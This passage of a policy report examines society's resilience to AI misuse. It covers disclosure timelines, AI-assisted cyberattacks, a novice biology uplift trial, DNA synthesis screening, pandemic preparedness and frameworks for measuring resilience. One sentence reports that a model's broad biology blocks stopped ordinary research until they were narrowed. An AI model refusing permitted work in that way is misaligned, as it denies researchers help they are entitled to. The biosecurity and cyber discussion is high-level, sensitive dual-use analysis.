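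Despite these risks, Anthropic will shorten its deadlines from January 2027, giving maintainers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other people increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months. After a fix comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details.

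If attackers have a 20% chance each month of discovering a particular flaw themselves, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three months (1 − 0.8^3). A shorter disclosure deadline therefore helps a lot if it makes maintainers fix the flaw sooner. If maintainers are already working as fast as they can, the flaw just becomes public earlier.

Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by including a suggested fix with its reports where possible, and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The longer deadlines are sensible, but they leave some of the most important systems exposed for longest. The policy would be easier to judge if Anthropic published how many flaws were still unfixed at their deadline, before and after the change.

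### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks by people using AI rose in the autumn, although the evidence for AI's role is stronger in some reports than in others.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying illicitly resold access to other models. The agency's description of how attackers used AI is good evidence that AI was involved, but "a marked rise" gives little indication of the scale.

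Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that AI is the suspected cause of many of these breaches, but suspicion is much weaker evidence than tracing them to AI. The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks, since one break-in at a company that stores data for others may lead to many reports.

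On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

### Was the head start long enough?

The rise began about five months after Glasswing. In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The attackers in Britain didn't wait for such models, because cheap open ones were good enough for their purposes.

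The head start was too short to finish the repairs to open-source software. When the attacks began to rise in September, Anthropic knew of only 421 fixes, and nobody knew how many users had installed them.

It's much less clear that faster repairs would have stopped many of these attacks. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This suggests that most attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and stolen passwords. Glasswing, however, mainly looked for unknown flaws. The project may have prevented other attacks, but there is no way to count them.

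A better test would be to sample the autumn's break-ins and find out how the attackers got in. If they often used flaws that had no fix, the repairs were too slow. If fixes existed but the victims hadn't installed them, the bigger problem was installation. And if most attackers logged in with stolen passwords, finding more flaws would have made little difference.

The NCSC's statement supports the case for resilience, because it suggests that society can withstand most of these attacks with existing measures. But the attacks that succeeded show that many organisations hadn't put those measures in place, despite years of advice. The statement also covers only attacks the agency had seen, and attackers may change their methods once easy targets become rare.

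### The lesson of fuzzers

The history of automated bug-finding tools is a reason to expect AI to help defenders in the end. One such tool, the fuzzer, feeds huge numbers of strange inputs to other software and checks for crashes. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and organisations working on cyber defence paid for much of the tools' development.

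Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society adapted to one huge improvement in finding software flaws without restricting the tools, and may not need extraordinary restrictions for the next one.

The comparison with fuzzers is useful, but language models can do more. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video-processing program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Models can also write exploits and carry out much of an attack, whereas a fuzzer produces a crash that an expert still has to interpret. A model may therefore give real help to a criminal who wouldn't know how to use a fuzzer's output.

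Fuzzers also helped organisations with programmers first. Google could run a fuzzer on its browser, fix the crashes and send the new version to users automatically. A school with one part-time technician doesn't write its own software, and it may not have a complete list of the programs it runs. A better tool for finding flaws would mostly give the school a list of flaws that its technician doesn't have time to read.

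Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are now at real risk. They consider Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They propose extending AI-assisted testing to these organisations. They also propose that bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, cover more than technology companies' products.

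A test that finds 50 weaknesses in a hospital's network helps only if someone can fix them, so any testing programme should also pay for repairs. Where possible, it is better for someone outside the hospital to do this work. For example, a supplier can install updates automatically, or a regional team can manage the networks of 30 small hospitals.

### Measures that work against unknown flaws

Fixing one flaw stops the attacks that depend on it, but other measures protect against many attacks, including ones that use undiscovered flaws.

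Suppose a hospital's systems have 10 unfixed flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance each year of getting in through each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in in a given year is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Fixing one flaw lowers it only to 37%, and fixing five lowers it to 23%. If a break-in would cost the hospital $10 million, the expected loss is $4 million a year with no fixes and $2.3 million with five.

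Now suppose the hospital fixes none of the flaws but keeps good backups and divides up its network, so that a break-in costs $3 million instead. The expected loss is $1.2 million. If it also fixes five flaws, the expected loss falls to about $700,000. The costs are invented, but the example shows why a small organisation might want to improve its backups before working through a long list of flaws.

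| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw | Stops attacks that use that flaw | Attackers may use another |
| Multi-factor authentication | Makes a stolen password insufficient for logging in | Doesn't stop attacks that bypass the login |
| Network segmentation | Divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest | An administrator's stolen account may open every part |
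| Logging and monitoring | Helps staff notice an intruder and work out what happened | Someone has to look at the alerts |
| Offline backups | Let an organisation restore data that an attacker has encrypted or deleted | Can't make stolen data private again |
| Practised recovery | Shortens the time that essential services are down | Takes staff away from their normal work |

Anthropic gave similar advice in its May update. It recommended faster software updates. It also recommended multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and detailed logs, because these improve security even if a particular fix arrives late.

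Segmentation is especially useful for old equipment. A hospital that can't update a scanner can put it on a separate part of the network, where it can send images to the hospital's records system but can't connect to the internet. The scanner's security flaws remain, but an attacker has a much harder time reaching them. The hospital has to test this setup carefully, because blocking the wrong connection could stop doctors from seeing the images.

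Rewriting old programs can remove many flaws at once. On Anthropic's dashboard, most of the flaws with public CVE records (entries in a standard catalogue of vulnerabilities) are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most of these errors, including undiscovered ones. Some Glasswing members could use AI to translate old code into these languages. Such translation used to be too slow and expensive for many projects. The new version still has to behave exactly like the old one, and users have to install it.

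Recovery is the last protection against an attack, and it is easy for an organisation to overestimate how well it could recover. It may have a copy of every file but no working computers to restore them to, or find that the attacker deleted the backups first. The only way to be confident is to practise restoring the most important systems from scratch and measure how long it takes. A hospital, for example, needs to know how many hours it can treat patients using paper records, and make sure it can restore its essential systems within that time.

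## Preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks

Once an infection has started to spread, nobody can undo it the way a company can restore its files after a cyberattack. Biological attacks are also harder to carry out than cyberattacks, because so much of the work is physical. Both differences affect where a government should try to stop biological attacks.

### Why information is not enough

Besides instructions, an attacker needs biological material, equipment, a place to work, the skill to carry out procedures that often go wrong, and a way to expose people to the result. An attacker can fail at any of these, and buying materials or using a laboratory also risks detection.

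The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. According to the American think tank CNAS (2024), terrorists, lone attackers and apocalyptic groups have an unnerving record of attempts but have had limited success because the work is so complex.

Some of the skill needed for a biological attack is tacit knowledge, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by practice or by watching someone else. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that AI has not yet removed the need for synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that governments should act at these points while they still can.

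### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

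The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added before the study ended. The models ran without safety classifiers.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

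The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they didn't help.

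Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

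If AI multiplied the success rate of every step by 1.42 and the steps were independent, it would multiply the success rate for completing three steps by about 2.9 (1.42³). The pooled model's estimate for completing all three central tasks was only 1.32. A likely reason is that the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks, so the tasks weren't independent.

The participants found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows the hand movements. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices were unlikely to notice. Using the models more didn't predict success in the cell task.

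In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack, since participants got an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain anything illegally. But each participant had at most 156 hours, about four full working weeks, while a determined group could spend years.

### What newer models change

The models in the trial are well over a year old, so the trial's upper estimate of 2.62 should not be used as a limit on what current models can do. The errors with DNA sequences are probably the most outdated finding. As mentioned earlier, by June 2026 Anthropic's models were beating specialised protein models at predicting changes to a virus's shell. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs.

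These are expert-level tasks, but they don't show that a beginner could now do the laboratory work. The need for practical skill may last longer than the sequence errors did, although models that can correct someone's technique from video would reduce that need too. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

Tests on a computer are quicker to repeat than an eight-week trial, which makes it easier to keep up with new models, but they can't measure whether someone could keep cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without scientific backgrounds for written questions and 47 with programming experience for longer tasks.

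Experts disagree about how dangerous AI already is. Steph Guerra, lead author of a report by the research organisation RAND, told Owens in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Panjabi reports that Bill Gates thinks AI crossed several thresholds this year, including one for biological attacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

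Trained researchers may also be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals, and the company banned the accounts. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* describes it as encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity. But trained researchers can spot a model's mistakes and already have some of the practical skill, so the novice trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help them.

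### Six defences compared

The entries below are rough judgements for a rich country in December 2026.

| Defence | When it helps | What it covers | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Before an attack | Mainly known dangerous sequences | Many buyers and suppliers have no legal duty |
| Early detection | Days or weeks after the first infections | Known pathogens, or nearly any with broad sequencing | Patchy |
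| Attribution | Weeks to years after an attack | Engineered pathogens, if they carry recognisable signs | Partly still in research |
| Respirators and clean air | At once, if already in place | Most airborne pathogens | Uneven stockpiles, few well-equipped buildings |
| Vaccines and treatments | At once from a stockpile, otherwise after months | Usually one pathogen or family | Good for a few known threats |
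| Hospital capacity | Throughout an outbreak | Almost any illness | Little spare staff or space |

### Screening DNA orders

Researchers often order DNA online instead of making it themselves. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA, and keeps a record.

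*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy for buyers with federal life sciences funding. They will have to use approved suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains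 that violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money are exempt. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut one that does. This may be why major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that covers the whole market.

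Two bills in Congress could close the gap. Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate's S. 3741 had not moved since January. The House's H.R. 10197, introduced on 31 August, went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

| Place | Legal status of synthesis screening |
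|---|---|
| United States | A condition of federal life sciences funding, in full force from October 2027. No general law |
| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act was at first reading in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary government guidance, published in October 2024 |

National screening rules in the EU differ or don't exist, according to the text of the EU proposal published by the Council of the EU. Health ministers held only a first debate on the act in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. American rules may influence screening abroad before the act takes effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

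Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the American policy but pointed out weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover synthesisers already in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering its DNA. The standards agency NIST has to write the rules and test the screening systems quickly, without an assured budget.

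Even good screening will miss some orders. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, about 28% of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep the identities of these suppliers secret. An attacker choosing at random would have a 72% chance of picking a supplier that catches the order, and the FBI may then question them.

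In the longer term, AI could design a dangerous sequence that isn't on any list. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists won't be enough once novel organisms are relatively easy to design, though it considered designing them well beyond the AI systems of the time. One answer is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles, but this is harder because researchers often can't reliably predict a sequence's function.

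### Detecting an outbreak early

An outbreak that doubles every five days grows eightfold in 15 days. A health agency that notices it 15 days earlier might face 500 infections instead of 4,000.

Doctors usually notice a new disease only when several patients have unusual symptoms. Testing wastewater can be faster, because infected people may shed a pathogen before they see a doctor, or without ever feeling ill. Ordinary tests detect particular pathogens, while metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can also detect pathogens nobody expected. Sequencing costs more, and a rare pathogen is easy to miss among harmless microbes.

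The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes American biosecurity governance as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. Early detection helps only if someone acts on it, and acting is difficult when the first evidence is a few ambiguous cases.

Panjabi recommends agreeing on triggers in advance. After H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village in 2023, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already decided that sustained spread between people would be the trigger. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and advised waiting.

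He proposes similar triggers for AI, such as evidence that a non-expert has used it to solve a problem that previously required expert judgement, or that someone has ordered a dangerous sequence generated by AI. Agreed triggers would be especially useful in biology because it may have no obvious danger threshold.

### Finding out who was responsible

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. Investigators compare the pathogen's genome with known strains and look for signs of genetic engineering. They combine this genetic evidence with police and intelligence work.

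Tracing an outbreak to its source can take a long time. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, nearly seven years after it appeared. Better forensic tools might deter a state that fears retaliation, though not an attacker who expects to die. Such tools could still help police find an attacker's accomplices or prevent a second release. An AI-designed pathogen might not resemble any laboratory's earlier work, so investigators will need new methods to recognise it.

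### Respirators and cleaner air

A well-fitted respirator removes most airborne particles from the air its wearer breathes, whatever pathogen they carry. Hospitals and essential workers can use respirators from the first day of an outbreak if they were bought in advance. Reusable respirators are especially suitable for stockpiles because each can protect a worker for months.

Clean indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light can inactivate microbes. In a well-mixed room, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the concentration of a pathogen that someone is breathing out. Clean air protects people less when they are standing face to face, and it doesn't protect them against diseases that spread through food or water.

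Partial measures can be enough to stop an outbreak when combined. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and respirators and clean air each prevent 40% of infections. Either measure alone lowers the number to 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing, but both together lower it to 0.9 (2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the outbreak shrinks. The 40% figure is invented, and it is optimistic because many infections happen at home.

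Refitting a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take years, so someone has to pay for it before an outbreak starts.

### Vaccines, treatments and hospitals

Scientists can design a candidate vaccine within days of seeing a pathogen's genome, but testing and manufacturing it take much longer. For Covid-19, about 11 months passed between the publication of the genome and the first authorisations based on large trials. Many governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI now aim to cut this to 100 days.

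Even in 100 days, an outbreak that doubled every five days would grow a millionfold (2^20). In practice, growth slows as people avoid each other and become immune, but the example shows why vaccines can't be the only defence. Respirators, clean air and early detection give people more time to develop and distribute vaccines.

Countries can prepare by developing prototype vaccines for families of viruses, then adapting one when a new virus in its family appears. They can also stockpile drugs and vaccines for known threats such as smallpox and anthrax. Stockpiled drugs and vaccines are available immediately, but they might not work against a deliberately altered pathogen. AI may speed up some of this work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, countermeasures and forensics.

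Hospitals can treat patients whatever caused the illness, but beds are of little use without nurses, oxygen and protective equipment. Hospitals can add beds in days by postponing other operations, but training an intensive care nurse takes years. Because outbreaks grow exponentially, extra capacity fills quickly. If patient numbers double every five days, a hospital that doubles its capacity gains only five days.

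### The Belfer Center's programme

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from August 2026 led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, combines most of these defences with restrictions on AI. It argues that potential attackers will be less tempted if they expect an attack to fail or to stay small.

| Stage | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Biosecurity tests for advanced AI models, controlled access to the riskiest biological data, mandatory DNA screening, safety rules for all laboratories |
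| Detection | A national monitoring system with legal standards for coverage and speed, paid for by a multiyear fund |
| Attribution | A permanent forensic programme and a reference library of engineering signatures |
| Readiness | A reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government can call on in an emergency |
| Response | Hospitals with standing arrangements for clinical trials, prototype vaccines, and rapid supply of tests and protective equipment |
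| Resilience | Emergency teams, regular exercises, more domestic drug manufacturing, cooperation with other countries |

The reserve is modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines agree in advance to lend aircraft to the military. Standing arrangements for clinical trials are especially useful because they shorten one of the slowest parts of developing a vaccine or drug, and they would help in any epidemic.

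The deterrence argument applies less well to attackers who would be satisfied with a small number of deaths or don't think carefully about their chances. Against them, preparation mainly limits the damage. The report also presents its 22 main recommendations as a package. That makes sense for measures that depend on each other, but it gives little guidance on which to choose if a government can afford only five.

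### Attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks

Restrictions on AI design tools help mainly against deliberate misuse. Detection, clean air and vaccines also help against natural outbreaks and accidental releases, which the Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) calls a serious existing vulnerability. Stricter laboratory rules reduce accidents and can make pathogens harder to steal, but they have no effect on viruses that jump from animals to people.

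Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a natural pandemic, a 0.6% chance of an accidental one, and a 0.4% chance of one caused by an AI-assisted attack. Suppose also that a natural or accidental pandemic would cost $10 trillion. One policy would restrict AI models and prevent half of the AI-assisted attacks. Another would improve preparedness and cut the damage from every pandemic by 10%.

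| Policy | Annual saving if an attack costs $10 trillion | Annual saving if an attack costs $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI models | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Improve preparedness | $30 billion | $46 billion |

All the figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends heavily on how much worse a deliberate attack could be than a natural pandemic. The two policies save the same amount if an attack costs about $16 trillion. The example also assumes that preparedness works as well against an attack as against a natural outbreak. This may overstate its benefit, since an attacker might choose a pathogen that evades existing vaccines.

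Preparedness is the safer investment for a government that doubts AI-assisted attacks are likely. Even if the chance of such an attack were zero, preparedness would save $26 billion a year, while the restriction would save nothing.

### Is biology the strongest case for restriction?

Many people think so, mainly because of the scale of the worst event, discussed earlier, and because a contagious pathogen can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker.

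However, a restriction may cause only a short delay. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year in general ability, while improving ventilation or building a national monitoring system takes years.

Restrictions can also slow the research that produces vaccines and drugs. Guerra told Owens that open biological data and tools worry her more than companies' proprietary ones, which already have restricted access. But closing the open ones to everyone would slow scientific progress. She proposes tiers of access that let legitimate scientists use the most dangerous datasets. This would hinder research less than a complete ban, though like other vetting it would exclude some legitimate users. The broad biology blocks on Fable 5, which Anthropic later narrowed, show how easily a restriction can block ordinary research.

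DNA suppliers are often a better place to intervene than AI models. A supplier sees an exact sequence, a named customer and a delivery address, while an AI company may see only a question. Few researchers need the sequences on screening lists, so suppliers can screen orders strictly without disrupting most work. Screening also works against someone who used an open-weight model or no AI at all.

Physical barriers can't entirely replace restrictions on AI. Screening depends on recognising dangerous sequences, so a model that designs new ones would make it less effective. Automated laboratories, which carry out experiments on a customer's instructions, could reduce the need for practical skill. The case for restricting AI is strongest for abilities that would defeat the other defences, such as redesigning a pathogen to evade screening or vaccines. It is much weaker for general biology, where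 restrictions would hinder millions of students, doctors and researchers.

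## Building general resilience, measuring it and paying for it

Defenses such as DNA screening and software updates each address a specific kind of misuse. Other measures help against many kinds, including kinds that nobody has predicted, but they usually help only a little against each. That makes it hard to show that they work and to persuade anyone to pay for them.

### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation to AI as a cycle of three steps:

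1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure how well they work.

A government can use the measurements in the next round to expand, change or drop a measure. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. General resilience is broader, since a hospital with a backup generator can get through a power cut even if it never reviews its plans.

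Information for the first step arrives at different times. Before a company trains a model, reports of how much computing power it plans to use can give some idea of what the model will be able to do. Tests before release give firmer evidence. Later, usage data show what people do with the model, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Early information leaves more time to act. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work on protecting critical software before AI tools for finding flaws had spread widely.

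In the second step, researchers compare responses by their cost, the harm they prevent and the legitimate activity they disrupt. They can use models, controlled trials or natural experiments, in which some groups happen to get a measure before others. Sometimes no good response exists yet and someone has to invent one, as with airbags in cars.

The third step can take a very long time. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for such delays: the people who need to act may not know what to do, their institutions may lack money or skills, and some measures require several countries to cooperate. Delay is especially harmful with AI. If one round of the cycle takes three years, a government will still be evaluating its response to one generation of models when attackers are already using much better ones.

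### Measures that help against many threats

Governments can find broadly useful measures by comparing many possible crises and listing what they would have to do in each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that existing AI scenarios are underused because nobody has turned them into such lists. Crises as different as a cyberattack on hospitals, an engineered epidemic and widespread fake emergency broadcasts would all require a government to reach the public quickly and move staff to where they were needed.

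Incident reporting lets organisations learn from what went wrong elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends shared reporting for AI and notes that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data. Several large AI developers have promised to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But companies may hide incidents if reporting them leads to lawsuits, and the reports are useful only if someone passes on the lessons.

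Spare capacity means having more staff, equipment or suppliers than an organisation needs on an ordinary day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police at the same time, and cost businesses more than A$1 billion. An attack on a widely used supplier could have the same effect as this accident, and a second supplier would help in both cases. Spare capacity also has to cover everything a service depends on. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work.

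Public communication is another weak point. Facebook blocked news in Australia for eight days in 2021, which disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. A government that relies on one platform could lose it during an emergency, and attackers can now imitate an official's voice. People therefore need to know in advance where to find trustworthy announcements.

Emergency laws can set out in advance who may shut down a network, delay payments or take over medical supplies. This can save hours, but officials may abuse these powers or keep them too long, so the laws should specify what triggers the powers and when they expire.

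Recovery funds pay for repairs and compensate victims. They are most useful for organisations that would otherwise stay closed, such as a small clinic after a ransomware attack. Expecting a payment could make some organisations careless, so a fund might require applicants to have taken basic precautions, such as keeping tested backups.

### One threat or many?

Suppose a government has listed five threats, each with an expected annual harm of 100 units, and can afford only one measure. A specific measure would remove 60% of the harm from one threat, or 60 units. A general measure would remove 10% of the harm from all five, or 50 units, so the specific measure is better.

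Now suppose there are two more threats of the same size that nobody has listed. The general measure also removes 10% of their harm, which brings its total to 70, while the specific measure still removes 60.

| Situation | Specific measure removes | General measure removes |
|---|---|---|
| Five listed threats | 60 | 50 |
| Five listed and two unlisted threats | 60 | 70 |
| The same seven, but the general measure removes only 5% | 60 | 35 |
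| The same seven, but the specific measure's target causes harm of 300 | 180 | 90 |

The general measure matches the specific one when the unlisted threats add up to 100, or one-sixth of the total harm. With two unlisted threats, the total harm is 700, so the general measure has to remove at least 8.6% of it to match the 60 that the specific measure removes. An effect that small is hard to detect, so a government could easily assume it exists and fund a general measure that does almost nothing.

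The last row shows why a very large threat, such as a pandemic, can justify its own programme even if many other dangers are missing from the list.

If the government can afford two measures, it can fund a specific one and a general one. Together they would reduce harm by 124, compared with 120 for two specific measures aimed at different threats. The combined reduction is less than 60 + 70 because both measures reduce the harm from one of the threats.

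The danger outside the list is hard to estimate. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts haven't imagined many of the catastrophes that advanced AI could cause, and warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose systematically inventing and refining scenarios, then estimating the probability and cost of each, much as an insurer would.

A government could also check its old lists of threats. If a quarter of the harm in the last few years came from threats that weren't on them, the general measure in the example would remove about 67 and come out slightly ahead. This is only a rough guide, because the next few years may bring different surprises.

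Some threats are missing from a list only because the people who wrote it were focused on other threats. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorist attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. Adding the missing threat to the list may be the cheapest way to deal with such a gap.

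### Measuring a country's resilience

A general measure's small effect is easier to find if someone has recorded how resilient a society was beforehand. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (SCAF), by Milan Gandhi and colleagues, is an attempt to do this with indicators, which are measurable signs of something that nobody can measure directly. It has three categories:

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services or a shortage of hospital beds.
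- Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term preparation, such as training cybersecurity staff or requiring DNA screening.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, looking at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological attacks. The indicators often pointed in different directions:

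| Subject | Encouraging sign | Worrying sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | In the top tier of an international index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |
| Healthcare capacity | Fifth in the world on a health security index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Oversight of risky biological research | Second in the world on the same index | A score of only 50%, and no requirement to screen DNA orders |

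A high rank can therefore just mean that most other countries are worse. Gandhi and colleagues had no standard for how much resilience is enough, so they couldn't say whether Australia was well prepared. They sensibly didn't calculate an overall score, which would have depended on arbitrary weights.

The data were also patchy, even though they had chosen Australia partly because they expected good public data. One indicator of medical training came from a survey of six hospitals. For the number of cybersecurity professionals, they used the number of people in Australia who write software on GitHub, most of whom probably don't work in cybersecurity. The framework also describes a single moment, so it can't show whether a country is improving.

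The biggest gap is that nobody has shown that countries with good SCAF indicators suffer less harm. Covid-19 is a reason for caution, because the health security index in the table ranked the United States first in the world in 2019, but the country then had one of the highest death rates among rich nations.

Exercises would provide more direct evidence because they would measure what people can do rather than what plans and institutions exist on paper. A government could measure how many hours a hospital takes to restore its records, or what share of people receive and believe a test alert. These results would still miss some of the confusion of a real attack.

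### Measuring what companies contribute

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts SCAF to companies that supply AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Four of its 16 indicators concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company's agents are used and how much they can do without approval. Another four concern coping, such as whether someone can stop an agent quickly, and eight concern adaptation, including public incident reports, outside testing and defensive tools for others. Many of the indicators are about accidents as much as misuse.

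They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents best covered subjects that matched Microsoft's products, such as security software and ways to identify agents. They contained much less about commitments that could cost the company money, such as compensating people its agents harm or ruling out certain models in advance.

Counting passages would have been misleading. The indicator for risk thresholds had the most matches, 25, but Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft didn't rule out releasing a model in its highest risk category after further review and safeguards. The indicator for repairing harm had 15 matches, but the documents generally used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems.

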